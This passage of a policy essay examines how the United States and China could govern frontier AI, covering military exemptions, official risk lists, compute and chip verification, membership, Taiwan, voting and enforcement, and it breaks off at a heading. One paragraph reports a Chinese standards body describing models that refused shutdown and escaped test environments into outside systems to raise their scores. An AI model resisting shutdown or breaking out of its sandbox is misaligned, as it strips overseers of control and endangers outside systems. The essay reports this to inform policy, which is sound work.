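Most of the proposals cover only civilian AI. This is true of WAICO's founding agreement, a draft of the rules for the UN's scientific panel and dialogue, and the plan for an International AI Organization that would certify countries. The main reason is that few governments would let foreigners examine their weapons, and some would refuse to join a body that asked to. A civilian agreement can also start without the consent of defence ministries.

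Excluding military systems creates a loophole. A government could put a data centre under its defence ministry, train a model there without inspection, and later use it for civilian work as well. If the exemption applied to any system a government called military, a limit on training runs would in effect be voluntary.

A purely civilian incident channel would also leave out the accidents most likely to start a war. The American and Chinese experts whose proposals AsiaOne reported were worried about AI systems launching military cyber operations, as well as about nuclear command. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that governments may increasingly mistake technical failures for hostile acts.

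Armed forces are adopting AI quickly. A US directive requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, but does not specify which levels are appropriate. In June 2026, Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days, in a memorandum meant partly to speed up AI adoption, according to Tanner and colleagues. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, warned the UN Security Council about lethal autonomous weapons in September 2025, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported.

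Governments could narrow the loophole by exempting weapons and military operations but not the training of general-purpose models, whoever owns the data centre. A defence ministry would then have to declare a very large training run and confirm that it had tested the model for a short list of dangers, without saying what the model was for. Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered this, and both might refuse. They could still agree to use the incident channel for military accidents, since the two leaders' statements on human control of nuclear and military decisions imply that they see a danger there.

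### What each side has put in writing

The table compares the dangers named in official documents. The Chinese column combines versions 2.0 and 3.0 of TC260's framework, from September 2025 and September 2026. The European column follows the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The last column covers the US federal government, whose June order is also voluntary.

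| Danger | China | European Union | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes, including attacks that an AI begins on its own | Yes | Yes, the main subject of the June order |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, in official documents and in nuclear tests by the Department of Energy |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Outside the order's main focus |
| AI that improves itself | Yes, explicitly in 2026 | As a possible cause of loss of control | Outside the order's main focus |
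| Content and social stability | Yes, and central to binding rules | Only harmful manipulation | Outside the order's main focus |
| Export controls as a risk | Yes | No | No |

All three recognise cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction as dangers. Participants in a July discussion recorded by Tanner and colleagues thought international forums were converging on the same risks, partly because of the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report. Both reports cover biosecurity and cyberattacks, along with harm to jobs and personal autonomy. China also has a more technical framework for managing frontier risks, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a group that connects Chinese and Western safety researchers. But neither organisation can negotiate for the Chinese government.

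The Chinese government has written more about loss of control than the US government has. In version 3.0, TC260 describes models that refused to shut down, and others that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. California's law covers models that escape their developer's control, but the White House has dismissed talk of existential risk.

The Chinese position on self-improvement has changed quickly. Version 2.0 said that a sudden leap in AI's intelligence could not be ruled out in the future. A year later, TC260 wrote that AI was already showing a "self-accelerating" trend as models improved themselves, and that people should watch whether it outran their control. Western supporters of a halt could quote that sentence to Chinese officials, who would find it hard to dismiss as an American idea.

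How much Beijing would do about these dangers is less certain. Sheehan and Singer (2025) concluded in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese regulators and developers, which makes it better evidence of real concern than a speech at the UN. It isn't binding, but TC260 began work on a formal standard for grading risks ten days after publishing it. But according to AI Safety in China, the country's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms, not frontier risks. Version 3.0 also calls innovation the "first priority", and CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Policymakers with this view may accept tests but reject a halt.

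The Chinese and Western lists differ most on content. Democracies would not accept China's rules on political speech, and China would not give them up, so an international agreement would do best to leave speech to each country. Export controls are harder to set aside, because the United States regards them as part of its defence while China sees them as part of the problem.

Weapons may be a better place to start than hacking, the other danger that everyone recognises. The Asia Society notes that Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure make hacking a sensitive subject, while neither government wants other countries or groups to get help with biological or nuclear weapons. An early commitment could be as narrow as testing whether any general-purpose model above an agreed size can help a novice make a pathogen. Negotiators could write that commitment in both languages without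 using the word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

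## Checking compliance without giving away secrets

The best proof that a rival is keeping to an agreement would be its model weights, training data and code, which are also the secrets it most wants to keep. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an ideal scheme would show one side that the other is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Nuclear inspectors come close to this, because they can weigh plutonium without seeing a bomb design. Inspecting AI chips is harder, because the computation an inspector would need to check is itself secret.

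Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, break the problem into four questions:

| Question | Checks that could help answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the declared training or use happen as described? | Re-running parts of it, records signed by the chips, network monitoring |
| Does the declared model obey the rule? | Tests on computers that both sides have secured |
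| Did the known chips do anything else? | Network monitoring, power meters and other sensors |
| Are there chips that nobody declared? | Chip registries, satellite images, inspections |

Staff interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can help with all four. A cheat needs to get past only the weakest check. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching each of the first three kinds of violation but a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful cheat would build one and face only a 30 per cent chance of being caught.

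Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could each, if fully developed, cover all four questions. The three technical layers are security features in chips, network monitoring and physical sensors. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on them.

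### How many chips a training run needs

How much inspectors can rely on finding buildings depends on how many chips a forbidden run would take. NVIDIA's H100, which many proposals use as a unit, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose a developer gets 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP per chip

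A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which California's law starts, would then need about 32,000 chips. A run of 10²⁴, the ceiling in the draft treaty to halt superintelligence, would need about 320. NVIDIA's newer B200 is about 2.25 times as fast, which cuts the number of chips by more than half. Each B200 also draws more power, so the power demand falls by less:

| Chip | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP |
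|---|---|---|
| H100 | 32,000 chips, about 32 megawatts | 320 chips, about 0.3 megawatts |
| B200 | 14,000 chips, about 20 megawatts | 140 chips, about 0.2 megawatts |

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), analysts can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, on satellite images, but may miss smaller ones. With either chip, the 10²⁶ run would need a site large enough to find this way. The 320 H100s needed for the 10²⁴ run would fill only 40 ordinary servers, which fit in one room. If the developer took a year instead of 90 days, even the 10²⁶ run would need less than 10 megawatts. Inspectors can therefore enforce a rule at 10²⁶ partly by finding buildings, but to enforce one at 10²⁴ they have to track individual chips.

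### Finding the chips

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips against a registry like the one in Belfield's plan. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds inspections of chip factories to count the chips they produce. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips well because few companies are involved. For example, only three make the fast memory that the chips need. As a last resort, governments could halt production.

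Chips already in use are the harder part. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but it had located the buildings for only 15 per cent, in a search limited to large sites. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Even 300,000 chips as fast as an H100 could complete nine runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, or more than 900 runs of 10²⁴. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as violations require less compute, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other checks do. Yet the eight proposals they compared gave more attention to monitoring chips whose location is known.

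A trusted server can also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes at most 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 km and can't be in Shanghai. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this check as novel, meaning that nobody uses it for export control yet but existing technology would allow it. The check reveals nothing about what the chip is computing. But it requires the chip to reply, and a missing reply may only mean that the chip is broken.

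Officials can also compare a buyer's stated plans with its line of business. This is an established practice, and it would raise questions about a furniture maker with 10,000 AI chips. They could also audit how much computing power cloud companies supply to each client, which would be new and relatively invasive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares cloud companies to banks, which must watch for money laundering, but notes that a company with its own chips does not use an intermediary.

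Satellite images are available now and do not require anyone's permission. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment, because data centres have far more of it than other buildings. They can confirm a site from building permits and company documents, though these become scarcer as sites get smaller. Power use can give a rough idea of whether a data centre is training models or serving customers, but Baker and colleagues consider it too coarse to settle any of the four questions.

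Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately if governments let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. They could count chips, compare serial numbers with the registry and install cameras that show if they have been tampered with. They could also borrow an IAEA practice and check a building's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. A visit is good evidence of how many chips a site holds, but not of what the chips are computing.

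Inspectors may also never be sent. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University in Sweden, notes that states have historically not used challenge inspections against violators backed by a great power. It proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger a visit automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would bypass the American and Chinese vetoes in the draft halt treaty. However, it requires on-site sensors, so it would work only in places a country had already declared.

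### Checking what the chips did

To check a declared training run, auditors could repeat small parts of it. Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. The auditors would choose some intervals at random, start from the earlier copy, run the declared code on the declared data and compare the result with the later copy. They don't need to repeat much. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is

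1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 1 per cent of records are false, 300 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If 0.1 per cent are false, it would take 3,200 checks to have a 96 per cent chance. The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the data centre.

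The auditors would need the weights for this, so they would have to work somewhere that keeps the weights secure. Baker and colleagues suggest a small computer cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply and operate the machines, so it could trust the results. The inspected side would control the room, search people leaving it and let out only a small amount of information, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". Auditors could also run safety tests on a declared model there. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board counts such tests as part of AI verification, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*.

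The same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so auditors who re-run a developer's declared work must decide how large a difference to accept. A dishonest developer might also be able to produce a plausible record of training that never happened. Re-running cannot detect work that the developer never declared, which is the purpose of network monitoring.

In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, all data entering or leaving a data centre passes through a device that computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal its contents. The other country receives only the hashes. It can later pick some and require the developer to bring the original data to a protected facility, where auditors check that it matches the hash and fits the declared work. Harack, Trager and colleagues proposed similar "digital perimeters"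 around data centres in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025).

This would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of a declared data centre. It would not directly stop the training or help with undeclared sites, and it depends on guards or cameras to make sure no other cable leaves the building. Cankaya and colleagues designed the device for sites with 100,000 chips or more, and estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Monitoring the traffic between chips inside a data centre would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues say the strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment around each chip.

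Physical sensors are simpler. They measure the chips' power use or temperature, and auditors check whether the declared work explains the readings, within a margin of error. If auditors could account for the work of 100,000 chips only to within 5 per cent, 5,000 of them could be doing undeclared work. In 90 days, those 5,000 could complete 15 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP but less than a sixth of a run of 10²⁶, so sensors are much better suited to a high limit than to a low one.

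Mechanisms built into the chips could provide the most information about compliance. One of them, secure boot, ensures that a chip runs only approved system software. That software could keep a signed record of the code and data the chip used. Another, confidential computing, lets two parties feed encrypted data into a program that both have examined, so one side could test the other's model without seeing the weights. NVIDIA, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and AISI, the British institute, has piloted it with Anthropic for confidential safety tests.

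Few experts would trust today's versions against a determined government. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024. A company often can't repair a hardware flaw in a chip after manufacture and would have to replace it. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion. At the same price per chip, replacing all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would cost about $600 billion. Built-in mechanisms therefore make the most sense for future chips, while network monitors and sensors can often be added to existing ones.

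Some of this equipment is now at the prototype stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network monitoring with re-running on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, which is still far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to servers with H100s and lets a government-funded team attack it. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, so the results should be more useful than a company's own demonstration. Amodo also reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support such tools.

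### Asking the people who work there

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so governments could start them quickly. Inspectors would meet employees regularly and ask a narrow set of agreed questions, such as whether a declared training run was the only one. Employees could see some of what their employer had declared, report violations anonymously and perhaps receive a reward. Limiting the questions protects trade secrets and makes it easier to notice when two people's answers conflict.

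Relying on people to report violations works best when many people know about a project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the technical paper for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 94 per cent. With 30 people, it would be 26 per cent. But the chances are not independent, because a government that breaks a treaty can choose loyal staff and threaten all of them at once. An engineer in a military laboratory who expects prison for reporting a violation is unlikely to do so, whatever the reward.

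AI could also weaken these checks by reducing the number of people involved, but even if AI systems do most of the engineering, someone still has to build the data centre, maintain it and decide what it is for. Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the other side's permission. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, but a small country would have to take the agencies' word for what they found.

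### What chip-based checks miss

As better algorithms reduce the compute that dangerous AI needs, all the technical checks become weaker, as do the halt treaty's FLOP limits. A new idea may also leave no trace in a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how governments could check compliance with limits on research. This is easier at present because researchers need compute to test their ideas and few people can advance the frontier. The paper also predicts that AI systems will take over much of the research, which would make tracking the experts less useful.

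Better algorithms also leave less time to respond to cheating. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. A year later, at the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in about 97 days, leaving inspectors a third of the time to find the cluster before the run finished.

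Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches a similar conclusion about growing compute with a mathematical model of two countries that agree to pause. Cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from the pause. As compute grows, the time to respond shrinks and the agreement becomes harder to sustain. In Gan's calculations, the agreement could hold until month 25.5 if both countries also did matching safety research and verified it, and until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the overall trend is hard to dispute. Baker and colleagues also doubt that verification can hold back a fixed level of ability indefinitely. In their view, its purpose is to ensure that governments understand the newest systems and have time to prepare defences before similar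 systems spread.

Developers can also spread training over many smaller sites, none of which stands out on a satellite image. A registry would still help because it would track chips wherever they go. Whistleblowers would help too, since a scattered project may need more people, any of whom could report it. Inspectors would have to add up the computing power an organisation controls across all its sites instead of judging each building by its size.

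Existing models are harder to monitor because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a small deployment could fall within the sensors' margin of error. Chip features or close network monitoring might confirm that a closed model runs only on approved machines, but they can't do this for an open-weight model.

### What each side would fear

A network monitor would be ideal for spying because it has access to the secret data on the network. Baker and colleagues warn that such a device could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. Inspectors are also a risk, since an expert might learn a valuable training method from a short conversation. Declaring who owns which chips reveals much less than declaring what the chips computed, so governments could exchange ownership lists long before they trusted each other with records of the computations.

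Chinese officials would have reason to distrust features built into American chips. On a chip with secure boot, the manufacturer normally decides which system software may run. Some designs would also slow a chip down unless it regularly received a digital licence. A treaty body could use this to stop a forbidden training run, but a hostile government could also use it to disable another country's hospitals in a crisis. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches, so this fear has some basis. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version in which the owner of the chips issues the licences and the other side can only see that it has done so. The United States would have doubts about Chinese chips too, since it would have to trust records signed by hardware from a company like Huawei.

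Both armed forces would worry about disclosing their own sites, because a list of data centres could serve as a list of targets in a war. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were, and large data centres are already visible from space. The work inside is more sensitive, so a government could let inspectors count the chips at a military site but refuse any monitoring of their use. The other side would then have to assume that those chips might be used to break the agreement, so the exemption would be tolerable only if it covered far fewer chips than a forbidden run needs.

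American officials also fear that China would cheat. Cankaya and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance, who said he didn't know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might not. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, critics of talks with China argue that Beijing has often been dishonest about arms control. If they are right, that is a reason to refuse an agreement based on promises, but a weaker objection to one based on checks that work even when one side lies.

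### Equipment and inspectors that both sides could trust

The two countries could reduce the fear of hidden functions by building the monitoring equipment together. In the version Baker and colleagues outline, both would use the same simple, published design. Each could oversee production, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. If one device in 20 had been altered, dismantling 60 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered device. The devices would have no internet connection, so they couldn't easily send secrets out or receive an order to sabotage the data centre.

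Even joint production might not be enough for complex chips. A survey that Cankaya and colleagues cite found no single method that could assure a buyer that a highly capable adversary had not tampered with a chip. Their own design therefore avoids any processor that both sides must trust. Passive splitters copy the light in the cables, so the inspected country can see which hashes the other side receives and calculate for itself whether they are correct.

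Despite their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring and on-site inspection techniques, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to discuss something similar for AI. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues set out ways to turn governance goals into claims that the two countries could check, and considered how the countries could develop the equipment in a way both would trust. They found that the methods differ in maturity and need more testing, with public authorities and industry involved.

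Neutral inspectors would address the fear of spying more directly. A third party has less reason to steal a model than a rival does, although a rival could bribe its staff. A neutral inspectorate would also take longer to set up and would have no intelligence service of its own. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews. Auditors who had seen sensitive material could also agree to live in isolation for a time, an idea they take from Harack and colleagues. AI auditors might eventually do the work and then have their memory erased, but each side would want to know who had trained them.

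Verification equipment is not ready for a treaty signed today. In the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes that a pause now would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. This fits RAND's assessment. Better tools would let data centres run again under supervision, which would make an agreement much cheaper. Funding has been small for the task. Baker and colleagues record $4.1 million in grants for one leading approach in 2024, which would have bought fewer than 140 H100 chips.

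Governments can test verification tools before they agree on a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests trying out location checks and cloud audits on exported chips, where the United States already wants them. China would have little reason to help, because it is the target of the export controls. Both countries would have more reason to join a test with an open-weight model. Engineers from each side could re-run parts of its training on a shared cluster and try to fool each other's monitors. Since the weights are already public, a failure would reveal a flaw in the equipment without exposing either country's most valuable secret.

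## Who would sit, vote and enforce

Even with perfect monitoring equipment, governments would have to decide who sends the inspectors and who acts on what they find. Those decisions depend on which countries belong to the institution and how they vote. A small group can decide faster, but it leaves more countries subject to rules they did not help write.

### Two founders, nine or 193

The United States and China could make an agreement alone. Together they have about 90 per cent of the known compute in large clusters, and only two governments would have to agree, rather than nine founders or all 193 members of the UN. Scher and colleagues keep the number of decision-makers low in their draft halt treaty so that the rules can change quickly. Other members could suggest amendments, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the United States and China agreed on it, so a member such as Brazil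 could face new limits on its researchers without having had a vote.

Forethought prefers nine founders, drawn from America's closest intelligence partners and the chip-making countries. It expects this group to be easier to set up than a UN-led project, less vulnerable to Security Council deadlock, and less likely to make concessions to authoritarian governments. But it expects the group to have less legitimacy and be less likely to include China, and calls its list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

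Researchers at MIRI, the institute behind the draft halt treaty, argue that a coalition can succeed without every country joining if it controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. This argument is convincing when applied to a small country that has to import its chips, but much less so when applied to China.

Even friendly countries can struggle to agree. In November 2026, the United States tried to turn Pax Silica, its supply-chain initiative, into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions, the American use of "superintelligence" and possible limits on their freedom to regulate. Ten countries, including the United States and India, signed the new declaration in San Francisco, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign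 Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). That is fewer than half the number that had backed the original declaration by August.

A body open to every state has the best claim to speak for everyone, but its members agree on less. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 AI governance bodies and agreements. Those that select members by shared values concentrate on rights and safety, while those open to all give more weight to sovereignty and development. The choice of members therefore strongly influences the agenda.

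*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts that all of UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, after Russia, Iran and others had strongly opposed parts of it. However, the recommendation is not binding. Some states also have far more diplomats than others, so they can make more use of a seat.

Two founders could recover some legitimacy by letting other countries change the text before it takes effect. In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference. Other countries then won stronger promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology, and a requirement that the nuclear powers negotiate disarmament. An American-Chinese draft on AI could go through the same process. This would take longer than a private deal, but the two governments that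 matter most would already have agreed on the core terms.

### What Europe and other middle powers bring

European and Asian countries control parts of the supply chain that neither Washington nor Beijing can quickly replace. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes lithography machines, and two Japanese companies make about half the silicon wafers for advanced electronics, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. But this leverage works slowly, because machines already sold keep running. It also depends partly on the United States, since ASML makes their light sources in San Diego.

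The European Union can also enforce rules through its market, because a company must follow the EU's AI Act to sell a model there. Middle powers can host an organisation that neither rival would want in the other's capital, as Austria does for the IAEA and the Netherlands for the OPCW. Beijing might now object to some of the obvious hosts. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) lists the Netherlands and Singapore as members of Pax Silica, but not Switzerland.

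These countries have begun to organise. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for binding safety measures in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked for compulsory testing and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. On 9 November, the heads of state or government of nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government. They promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They can do this without American or Chinese signatures,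 but the results will provide little information about models they cannot test.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition that would deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. It argues that middle powers otherwise have to ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their independence after it wins the race to build one. The fear is reasonable, but Washington could put pressure on the members one at a time, for example by threatening Japan's security guarantee or Germany's car exports. The coalition would need to compensate each member for such losses, and even then it could not force the United States or China to stop.

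### Taiwan

Any plan to count chips at the factory needs Taiwan's cooperation, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. But Beijing regards Taiwan as its own territory and opposes its membership of organisations of states. Beijing cites the 1971 General Assembly resolution that gave it China's seat as grounds for keeping Taiwan out of UN bodies, even as an observer. Washington replies that the resolution does not settle who represents Taiwan's people. WAICO admits only states, so Taiwan has no realistic way to join.

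Taiwan belongs to some organisations that don't require members to be states. The World Trade Organization (WTO) admits separate customs territories, and Taiwan joined as one in January 2002, a few weeks after China. Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) has "member economies", and Taiwan has been one since 1991 under the name Chinese Taipei. An AI body could similarly define its members as "chip-producing economies".

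APEC's 2026 summit in Shenzhen showed how fragile such an arrangement can be when China is the host. Taiwan's government had asked Beijing for a written guarantee of equal treatment, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'* (2026). It also complained that its invitation had come by email instead of by letter. A Chinese spokeswoman replied that Taiwan could take part if it followed the one-China principle, APEC's memorandum and established practice, according to Global Times' *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle* (2026). Reuters' *Taiwan’s APEC envoy says he will speak with other members* (2026) notes that Beijing refuses to talk to Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te. Stan Shih, founder of the computer maker Acer, represented Lai at the summit (EconoTimes, 2026).

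The United States has also avoided the question of Taiwan's membership in its own initiative, Pax Silica. Taiwan issued a joint statement with the United States in January 2026 instead of signing, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. In June, Taiwan sent a deputy minister to the Pax Silica summit as a "non-signatory participant", Focus Taiwan (2026) reported.

Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA is the best model for compute controls. The agency recognised Beijing as China's only government in December 1971 and has since treated its relations with Taiwan as non-governmental. Its inspectors still visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the agency. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, with Taiwan also declaring itself bound by the treaty's principles.

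This would let inspectors count chips without deciding whether Taiwan is a state. But Taiwan would have no vote on a treaty that could restrict its most valuable industry, and it would probably not admit officials from Beijing to TSMC's factories. Inspectors from third countries could count the chips instead and report only the totals. Taiwan might also ask for a formal right to be consulted before the members change any rule on chip production.

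### Voting rules that both could accept

The last two columns of this table are inferences from how the two governments behave in other organisations.

| Rule | Example | Would Washington accept it? | Would Beijing accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | WAICO's first step | Yes, because nobody could outvote it | Yes, for the same reason |
| One state, one vote, simple majority | Most decisions of the IAEA's Board | Only for advice and technical work | Probably for training and standards, but not for limits on its own developers |
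| Two-thirds of states | WAICO, if consensus fails | Not for binding rules | It has in WAICO, which cannot inspect anyone |
| Weighted votes | International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Yes, if its share let it block decisions | Only if its share let it block decisions |
| Veto for named members | UN Security Council; the draft halt treaty | Yes | Yes |

Weighted votes are hard to agree on. Major IMF decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it can block them alone. If an AI body gave votes in proportion to known large-cluster compute, with 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, the United States could pass anything that needed two-thirds on its own. China could block a decision only if the threshold was above 85 per cent, because the other members would together hold 85 per cent. Beijing would therefore ask for a veto, or for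 votes based on something else, such as population.

Vetoes would get both countries to join, but they could make inspections useless, as they could in the draft halt treaty. Scher and colleagues modelled the treaty's surprise inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the voting rule. Under the convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council (31 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it.

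A better compromise would give the United States and China vetoes over amendments and training limits, but not over individual inspections. Both already accept this rule for chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They would have more to hide in a data centre, but the draft would make the rule easier to accept by capping surprise inspections at 20 a year for each country and letting the inspected country help choose the inspectors.

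### When a great power breaks the rules

Penalties work best against countries that depend on others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes withholding chips. This would probably work against a small "compute haven" (a country that attracts developers by leaving them unregulated), but not against the United States or China.

Wider sanctions would hurt more, but the target could retaliate. In 2025, the United States raised tariffs on China, China restricted exports of rare earths, and the two then agreed to a truce. Either country could also veto a Security Council resolution against itself. Suspending a member would remove its vote but not its chips, and a country determined to continue could withdraw.

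Court rulings have the same weakness. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours, and Washington vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. When a 2016 ruling went against its claims in the South China Sea, China declared it void.

Under the draft halt treaty, the council could find a violation and call for sanctions only if every member agreed, so an accused member could block the finding. If another government used its right under the treaty to attack the accused country's AI project, the council would review the attack, but the attacker could veto any criticism. In practice, the United States and China would have to rely on deterrence to hold each other to the treaty.

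Some agreements between great powers have held without an outside enforcer because each side preferred keeping the agreement to losing it. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, and inspectors from each country lived beside a missile plant in the other. No agency or court enforced the treaty, but each government could check for itself and build new missiles if the other cheated. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

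How well this works for AI depends on how fast each side can detect cheating. Suppose a month of secret cheating is worth five times as much to a government as a month of the agreement, and the other side leaves as soon as it finds out. If detection takes six months, cheating is worth 30 months of the agreement, so the government gains more by complying only if it expects the agreement to last longer than 30 months. If detection takes one month, the agreement only has to last longer than five. The example leaves out the possibility that six months of cheating produces a decisive lead, in which case no later penalty would matter.

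### Ratification and the next president

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it, and neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s. Approval can take many years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the Senate didn't approve it until 1990, two years after joint measurements at each other's test sites helped settle a dispute over verification. Both governments said they would observe the limit in the meantime. Governments that signed an AI treaty could likewise observe its terms while the Senate waited for better monitoring equipment.

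A president can make an executive agreement without the Senate's consent, but the next president can leave it just as easily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. An executive agreement would suit an incident channel, which mostly needs officials to answer messages. Letting foreign inspectors into private data centres would probably also require Congress to pass a law.

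Congress can also approve an agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for the first American-Soviet limits on long-range missiles. This route looks more promising for AI inspections because Congress could approve the agreement and create the legal powers at the same time. A later president who left the agreement would still need Congress to repeal the law.

Senate approval doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last. US presidents withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 without consulting the Senate again, though it had approved both. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and it is very unlikely to oppose Xi Jinping. Beijing can therefore commit faster, but outsiders would get less warning if its leaders changed their minds.

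President Trump's term ends in January 2029, about 25 months from now. If Beijing expected the next president to leave an agreement immediately, it would have a reason to cheat, based on the earlier example, unless inspectors could catch the cheating within about five months. American negotiators could reduce this risk by winning support from both parties early, even if they didn't need 67 Senate votes.

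### A role for companies

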